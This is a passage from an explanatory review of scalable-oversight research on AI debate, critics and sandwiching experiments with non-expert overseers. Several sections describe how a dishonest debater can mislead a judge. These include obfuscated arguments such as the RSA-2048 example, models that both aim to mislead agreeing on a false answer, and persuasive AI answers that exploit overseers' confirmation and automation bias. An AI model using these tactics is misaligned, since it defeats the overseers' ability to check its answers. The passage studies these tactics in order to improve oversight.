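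"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test of debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture, while the two debaters saw all of it. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Neither could lie about a pixel. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though it had to beat the strongest of the nine possible lies. Its success rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance, which is a good reason to make both systems commit to an answer before they argue.

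Irving and colleagues wanted to oversee systems that think better than people, but no such systems were available for general questions in 2018. As a substitute, they proposed experiments in which the debaters merely know more than the judge, which is the situation an overseer with a knowledge gap actually faces.

### What the theory promises

The mathematical case for debate assumes a judge who can carry out only short, mechanical checks. Alone, this judge can settle questions whose answers are quick to work out. With one system supplying evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. A debate with many rounds lets the judge settle every question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. This class of problems, called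 PSPACE, includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, where the judge only has to check the rules and count the final score.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes in the final check. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, because no real system could solve every problem in the class. It shows that, in principle, a judge's limited ability need not limit what the judge can oversee.

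Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object to theories of debate that attribute an AI system's advantage mainly to computation. They argue that it lies more in facts the system has learned. No physical machine, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest cases of the problems these theories consider. When an AI system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. They conclude that a theory of debate must explain how the debaters learn true answers from the judge's verdicts.

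In Lechner and colleagues' model, debaters receive a series of questions. For each one they propose an answer, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. If the judge never errs, the best strategy makes at most d mistakes, where d depends on how many possible judging rules the debaters have to tell apart and how hard that is. The researchers prove that if the judge gives a wrong verdict in k rounds, in some cases every strategy makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause only about k extra mistakes.

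If d is 20 and the judge errs on 100 of 10,000 questions, an ordinary learner might make somewhat more than 100 mistakes, while the debaters could make on the order of 2,000. That is a worst case, and the proof doesn't establish how often real questions resemble it. The number of mistakes can't grow much faster than this, because Lechner and colleagues give a strategy that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. Both results concern debaters that cooperate in learning from the judge, and the paper describes cases where cooperation works better than opposition. An overseer who misjudges a single answer makes only one mistake, so the results matter most when verdicts are used to train a system.

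### Errors that neither debater can locate

The early theory also assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this assumption failed when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew which step was at fault. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

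A debater can build a misleading argument by starting from a wrong answer and picking a claim that supports it. The claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim with others chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has enough false claims to support almost anything.

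Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A known test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found these factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that they exist picks a number X and argues that none are below X and none are above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent can't tell which without finding the factors. The opponent can only insist that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound proof.

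Checking random steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 30 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. The other 97% of the time, the judge finds no error, just as with a sound argument.

Debate mainly tests knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which Barnes and Christiano distinguish from knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. A doctor who has treated thousands of patients may be right to feel 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to write a step-by-step argument that makes a lay reader equally confident. A system with broad knowledge but unreliable reasoning may also make a poor opponent, because it can have learned a fact that refutes an argument without being able to work out which step the fact contradicts.

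Barnes and Christiano did find remedies for simpler tricks. In one such trick, a debater makes a vague statement and decides later what it meant. Their rules therefore let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater saved at the time of each statement, which doesn't know how the debate continued. A dishonest debater must then either commit to the details early, which exposes the flaw, or risk contradicting itself. This is the consistency check described in the previous section, except that a well-informed opponent chooses the questions.

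*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tackles obfuscated arguments by changing who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick one and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a moderate probability. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can't show his estimates are wrong, and her argument fails.

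Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a false argument without much more computing power than Alice. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

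The drawback is that Bob can defeat some true arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 independent claims, all of them true. Even if Bob gives each claim a 99% probability, the probability that all are true is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice would do better with an argument that remains convincing despite some doubt about its parts. To argue that a computer program is correct, for example, she could supply many tests that together make a bug unlikely, even if no single test is convincing.

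### Experiments in which the judge lacked the source

The first experiments with written arguments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument came with up to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question, too little to read the whole story. They were more accurate with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy.

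The two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals and gave a smaller group of selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain when unsure, the arguments still made no clear difference.

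Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge and held longer debates between hired debaters, some of them from a university debating team. Judges were significantly more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and they needed less information to reach a verdict. A comparison of human debaters with the weaker AI debaters of 2023 suggested that judges do better in debates but worse in consultancies when the speakers are more skilled.

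In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the answers to questions about a story. The judges were people and weaker models that couldn't read the story, and the debates helped both. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, made them less accurate. A consultant's skill helps whichever answer it defends, but in a debate the opponent is equally skilled, and the side defending the truth usually has better material.

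A newer study also suggests that a lone persuader gains little from arguing for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally good at persuading people of true and false claims when those people were initially unsure. The models were relatively less successful at arguing for a falsehood when people were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to whether people were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

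Debate could have helped these judges by giving them passages they hadn't read or by helping them judge the reasoning. Most of the evidence supports the first explanation. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the quotations accounted for the whole improvement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

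A method that finds the right facts is still valuable to an overseer who lacks them. But if debate helps mainly because of the passages the debaters quote, the overseer may not need their arguments. Two systems could each select the passages that best support opposing answers, and the overseer could read only those. This would also avoid the harm that persuasive but wrong explanations did in the fact-checking experiments by Si and colleagues. Both sides have to supply passages, because one system choosing alone could leave out the passage that decides the question.

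### Experiments in which the judge saw everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024), discussed in the previous section, also compared debate with consultancy on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, so the judge could be at a disadvantage only in ability. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the experiments where the text was hidden from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

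Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps such a judge. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic was assigned an answer to defend. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argues without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known ground truth.

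The judge's performance was measured by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. For correct solutions, F1 is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of correct solutions the judge approved, b the number of incorrect ones it approved, and c the number of correct ones it rejected. The F1 for incorrect solutions uses the same formula, except that a is the number of incorrect solutions the judge rejected. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 is right 75% of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.86 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

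| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
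| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was after reading the solution alone. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the debate.

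The judge also had to check what the critic said. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself. The successful judges tested the critic's objection, for example by running through an input where the critic said the program would fail. The other two judges did much less of their own checking when a critic was present, and treated the criticism as something to summarise rather than test.

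Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Without the later rebuttals, judges reached the same verdicts as in full debates in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so a second opinion had to include independent checking, not just more advocacy.

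Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were models. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so the critic's advantage may partly reflect general ability. But the results suggest a test that overseers can run before relying on a critic. On questions with known answers, they can compare their own verdicts with the critic's and see whether they really check its objections.

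A single written criticism also requires far fewer resources than a debate. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise.

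Checking a critic's objections can reduce the number of right answers an overseer sends back, but it can also lead the overseer to accept more wrong ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The critic raises 160 sound objections and 80 unfounded ones, and misses 40 wrong answers. An overseer who accepts every objection sends back 80 right answers. If the overseer instead checks each objection, recognises three quarters of the unfounded ones and mistakenly dismisses a tenth of the sound ones, only 20 right answers are sent back, but 56 wrong ones are accepted instead of 40. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more harm a wrong answer does than a delayed right one.

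### Human judges and weaker models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct what judges already believe. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Neither had a document the judge lacked. Across five experiments, 507 people chose a statement and rated their confidence before and after the debate.

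Among people who read a debate on the statement they had judged, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate result is encouraging but modest, since more than four in ten people were still wrong at the end. The published percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, of whom 15 more were right at the end than at the start. They started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had deliberately recruited many people with mistaken general beliefs.

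Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, but their figures do not establish this. In that experiment, people read a debate about one statement and then judged another on the same general subject. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, which did not differ significantly from chance. They infer that the benefit carried over because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% from the main experiment, but with groups this small, the true difference between the two could be as large as 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction.

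When the researchers combined the debate results with those of people who later discussed the debates in groups, 61.3% of the judgements made after the debate were correct, compared with 74% among people who were at least 75% confident. Combining independent judgements helped. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing their verdicts did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. An overseer with several colleagues may therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to have them confer.

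Models had mixed results in the same role. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not told them to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
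| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew the relevant facts, so they had little to learn from debate, and it led the smallest one to abandon many correct answers. The researchers also told some models to start from a false belief, which left more room for improvement, but only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly across the true and false starting beliefs combined. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after the debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

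Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. That would explain why people gained more than most of the models, although people and models differ in many other ways. It also fits the hidden-text experiments. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialist checked them. The questions tested factual knowledge, not long chains of reasoning, so the results apply more directly to an overseer who lacks facts than to one who can't follow a difficult proof.

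### Letting the systems resolve their disagreement

In a debate with assigned positions, a model must keep defending its answer even after its opponent has shown it to be wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) removes this requirement. Two models begin with different answers. In each turn, they identify the crux of their disagreement, which may be a premise, an inference or a smaller question. Each then revises its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the verdict.

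The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mainly scientific and academic, that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models, without a judge | 64.6% |

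Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, but debate was a weak baseline. It gave these judges no useful improvement over choosing at random between the two models' answers, which would have been right half of the time. Always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have beaten every method that used a judge. An overseer could often find out which model is stronger by testing both on questions with known answers.

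The judge also had little influence on the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the runs for which Jiang and colleagues report the judge's behaviour, it accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy therefore depended on how often the models agreed on the right answer. With the stronger judges in the study, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, probably because those judges could learn something from the opposing arguments.

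Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. Two models that share a misconception, or that both intend to mislead, can agree on a false answer and give the overseer no sign that it is wrong. Even honest models sometimes persuaded each other to abandon the right answer, and they reported their confidence much less accurately when they switched to a wrong answer or kept one.

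When AI systems disagree and then reach a consensus, the single point their disagreement depended on may be more useful to an overseer than the consensus, because checking a citation or a reasoning step may settle it. The overseer should ask what the systems originally disagreed about and why one changed its answer, and should check that reason before accepting the shared answer.

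## Sandwiching experiments with non-expert overseers

To test an oversight method, researchers need questions that the overseer can't answer but someone else can. Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed, places the model between non-experts, who know less about the task than the model does, and experts, who know enough to judge the result. The non-experts must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts score those answers only at the end.

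Bowman and colleagues, who first put the proposal to the test, describe the full procedure as one loop inside another:

1. Researchers choose a task for which the model has most of the necessary knowledge or skill, but which it performs unreliably when simply asked.
2. In the inner loop, the non-experts question, prompt or retrain the model until they are satisfied. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
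3. The experts score the result and compare it with what the model achieves under their own supervision.
4. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the oversight method and repeat the earlier steps.

In the methotrexate case, people with no medical training would decide which of the model's recommendations to accept, and a clinician would grade their decisions afterwards. Mistakes would do no harm, because nobody would act on the advice. If a method keeps succeeding at the first attempt, without correction from the experts, there is some reason to trust it where no expert is available.

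### What a success has to beat

A person working with a model should do better than either would alone; otherwise, one of them was no help. The comparison with the model alone matters because an overseer who accepts every answer matches the model's score without overseeing anything.

An overseer and a model together outperform the model alone only if the overseer corrects more answers than they spoil. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the overseer corrects 40% of the 250 wrong answers. That gains 100 correct answers, but wrongly overruling about 13% of the right ones cancels the gain. If the model answers 950 correctly, correcting 40% of the wrong answers gains only 20, and wrongly overruling about 2% of the right ones cancels that.

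A person and a model working together may score higher than the model alone even if the person catches no errors in its reasoning. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right 60% of the time on both kinds. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%, 12 points above the model, without the person examining a single argument. The whole gain comes from facts that the person knew and the model didn't, so it would disappear with a model that knew those facts too.

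Researchers should vary the model's lead in knowledge and its lead in reasoning separately. An overseer's contribution, whether facts or sound reasoning, loses its value when the next model improves in that area. A single score for the overseer and model working together doesn't show which of these the overseer contributed, so researchers can't use it to predict how long the benefit will last.

### The first experiment

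Bowman and colleagues simplified the procedure by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using questions with known answers instead of experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One task used exam questions from MMLU, which range from school subjects to professional qualifications. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The model received the whole story, while participants had five minutes, which was too little time to read it all.

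Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. The researchers excluded one participant from each task for scoring too high without the model. The one excluded from the exam task had scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The one excluded from the story task had scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. These two didn't fit the role of non-expert, but excluding them also removed the participants the model was least likely to help.

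| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person working with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks. The participants' notes also support the division of labour the researchers had expected. On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the model's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On the stories, they checked the model's claims by asking for quotations and searching the text for them.

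Access to the model also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On 84 of the exam questions, the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes decisions. They also noted that participants saw the correct answer after each question, which let participants learn which ways of questioning worked. An overseer in real use doesn't get that feedback.

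### A simpler explanation of the gain

In their reanalysis, Recchia and colleagues found that participants sent more messages before giving a wrong answer to an exam question (5.6 on average) than before giving a right one (4.5). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. If careful questioning had produced the gain, longer conversations should have helped. The simpler explanation they suggest is that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

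The published scores allow a rough check of this idea. Suppose people guess among the four options when they don't know an answer. To score 57.2% alone, they must know 42.9% of the answers, since 0.429 + 0.571/4 = 0.572. If they then accept the model's direct answer to every other question, they score 0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 75.6%. The participants actually scored 75.4%.

The estimate matches the result more closely than its assumptions justify. People don't always recognise what they know, and the model was probably less accurate than average on the questions that people found hard, which would lower the estimate. The message counts don't prove the explanation either, since harder questions may simply take longer. Still, the calculation shows that the result on the exam questions could have occurred without anyone catching a reasoning error.

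For the stories, however, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points below the actual score, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants could compare the model's claims with the text in front of them, so they probably did some real checking.

### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each of the 192 participants consulted GPT-3.5 about four two-choice questions, one per subject. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and assigned them so that its first answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four.

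Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their instructions included the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. Participants could not use the web, and they spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer.

Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Accepting the model's first guesses would have scored 75%, which is slightly but statistically significantly higher than 71%. The published figures also show where participants did worse than those guesses. The first row of this table can be derived from the other two.

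| Model's first guess | Conversations | Participant ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 473 (82%) |
| Wrong | 192 | 72 (38%) |
| All | 768 | about 545 (71%) |

Participants reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's guess was wrong, but ended up wrong in about 103 cases where its guess was right. Their questioning exposed errors but also led them to reject correct answers, which they had more opportunities to do because the model guessed right three times as often as it guessed wrong.

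The researchers read all 72 successful conversations. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction, combined several pieces of information to reach the answer, or both. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer, though it had guessed wrong before the study. The remaining 12 included cases where participants chose the right answer by mistake or learned nothing useful. So participants' own questioning clearly helped in 40 of the 192 cases (21%) where the model had started out wrong.

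Reading arguments for both answers made people less ready to follow the model. A typical participant who began undecided ended up 83% confident in the model's guess without the two arguments, and 74% confident with them. When the model's guess was wrong, participants who had read the arguments were right significantly more often, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant difference. The probabilities that people gave were less accurate when they had read both arguments, because the model was right three times out of four and the other group trusted it more.

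Participants also took tests of numeracy and reasoning. One reasoning test asked whether conclusions followed from their premises. For example, "All dogs have legs. German Shepherds have legs" does not imply that German Shepherds are dogs. If overseers contribute sound reasoning, people who do well on such a test should oversee better. Scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy in the main task, and numeracy scores had a correlation of 0.25. Two other tests, one of trick questions and one a logic puzzle, showed no significant link with accuracy. However, each person's accuracy was based on only four questions, so the measure was noisy and would hide all but a strong relationship.

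Finally, the researchers tried to turn good questioning into a method by giving GPT-3.5 the participants' conversations and telling it to imitate their strategies on 72 new questions. The model normally scored 75% on these questions, and only one participant's strategy raised that by nearly ten points, to 84.9%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, which Recchia and colleagues think mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider its answer.

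### Letting people search the web

Seven minutes without access to sources is a poor test of oversight, so the second study gave people more time and let them look things up. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Before researching each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. The answers were correct 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

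People with the suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Each person spent sixteen hours on research, but they got no more answers right than they would have by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, were right 73% of the time.

Scores varied much less, though, among people who saw only GPT-4's answers than among those who saw no AI answer. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 4 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second, as one would expect if most people in the first group adopted the same answers. Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 other participants, while two others in that group scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the best researchers back,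 but the possibility deserves a larger test.

GPT-4's suggestions may have failed because many were poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of the study, people who received the suggestions did significantly worse than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and let people research for longer.

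### Why research can strengthen a wrong belief

The most worrying result of the second study is that people's own research made them more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. They already leaned towards the answers after reading them, and they stood to earn money by being right. The research was not useless, because it raised their confidence less in wrong answers than in right ones.

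Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A related bias, automation bias, is the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. An overseer who knows that the system knows more is vulnerable to both biases.

One of the Lojban questions shows how an honest search can mislead. It asked for the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 said that *klaku* means to cry and *krixa* means to scream, which anyone can check in an online dictionary. But it also suggested checking whether the opening phrase means "At the funeral, I". A fact supports an answer only if it would be less likely to be true were the answer wrong. Both options begin with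 that phrase, so confirming its meaning doesn't help choose between them. Recchia and colleagues nevertheless suspect that people grew more confident whenever they confirmed any of GPT-4's claims.

Stating an opinion first did not protect people from this. Participants in both studies recorded a probability before seeing the model's answer, but most had little idea what was correct, so they had no firm view to defend.

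Expertise helps overseers somewhat when an AI is wrong, but less when they also read its reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and people saw only the suggestion, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online workers 76%. When they also read the AI's reasoning, tutors were wrong 75% of the time and online workers 80%, which was no longer a significant difference. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

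Hiding the system's answer does not always prevent bias, because overseers can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. That person knows before the review begins what the model will claim, and may have an employer who hopes the claim is true.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. In the version of their paper published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit their negative findings to the simple methods and settings they tested. But the biases are those of the human overseers, who have more reason to defer to newer models.

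### Larger experiments with newer models

Two large studies have since measured the most that non-experts could add. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people on questions about specialised knowledge, long texts and deception. On the test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between the two would have scored 77.8%. Choosing between them by confidence scored only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

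Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122. People improved mainly by adopting the model's correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong.

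A second form of help split each question into parts and had people answer the parts the model was unsure of. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about stories but did not raise it on the tests of deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts concerned what a conversation was about, not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. An overseer can answer every part correctly and still miss the fault if none of the parts covers it.

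Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help for tasks closer to everyday AI oversight. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people seldom picked the right one. On one set of questions, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they chose from the list. Splitting questions into parts also left people little to do, since the model had filled in 96% of the parts on one set. People without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for those with the two kinds of help. The same caution about causes applies here, but these figures are consistent with Recchia's finding that people lean towards an answer once they have seen it.

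Both studies also give a reason to keep the human overseer. Shi and colleagues found that people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of questions, and that people's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than two different models' errors overlapped with each other. Non-experts had something to add, but none of the methods reliably made use of it.

### Specifying software through small choices

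*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has people steer the work before it begins, rather than judge finished answers as in the experiments so far. Someone who wants a recipe-sharing website may not know what to specify, and may be unable to tell from thousands of lines of code whether the result is what they wanted. The system therefore breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks about them one at a time. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". After each branch, the system records the preference and revises the remaining questions. At the end, it writes a full specification.

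To score the results, the researchers had a language model write detailed specifications of real websites and treated each one as what the user wanted. The score is the share of requirements in that specification that the new one meets.

| Model writing the specification | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
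| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares the last two columns for Gemini, where ordinary conversation did worse than asking no questions. The improvement over asking no questions is 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

Almost none of this evidence involves people. A language model played the user in all 37 test cases, and another did the scoring. The researchers hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The scores rose as that person answered more questions, but one person's results can't show how well others would do.

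The experiment also reverses the usual knowledge gap, because the user knows what they want and the system has to find out. It usefully tests whether a system can collect those facts without overwhelming a non-expert, but it doesn't test whether the non-expert can catch a bad inference. When a user answers "don't know", the model makes the decision, and the procedure doesn't check whether that decision is good.

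### What the design cannot show

Sandwiching requires experts or an answer key, so it can only test oversight on problems that somebody can already judge. Applying its results to problems nobody can judge means assuming that errors no expert can see resemble those that experts can. Yin and colleagues extend the range a little by using specialists who can rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Experts also disagree, as the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* did, which limits how precisely anyone can score a non-expert.

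Many sandwiching experiments, including most of those on debate, instruct a model to defend a wrong answer. This gives overseers plenty of errors to catch, and it is a sensible way to prepare for a system that tries to deceive them. But a model defending an answer it would not have chosen may argue badly or contradict what it says elsewhere, while a sincerely mistaken model may be consistent and convincing. Overseers who catch the first kind of error may therefore miss the second. Recchia's studies avoided this problem by using answers that the models gave without being told what to defend.

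Experiments with short questions also do not show that a method still works in daily use, where the answers are long and nobody scores the overseer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

These studies don't vary knowledge and reasoning independently, which is their largest gap for overseers who know less but reason more reliably. Bowman's participants knew some facts that the model didn't. Recchia's participants knew few relevant facts, so if they missed a bad inference, they could have reasoned poorly or not understood the terms. Both teams compared people with a model whose knowledge and reasoning ability were fixed.

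### An experiment that would separate knowledge from reasoning

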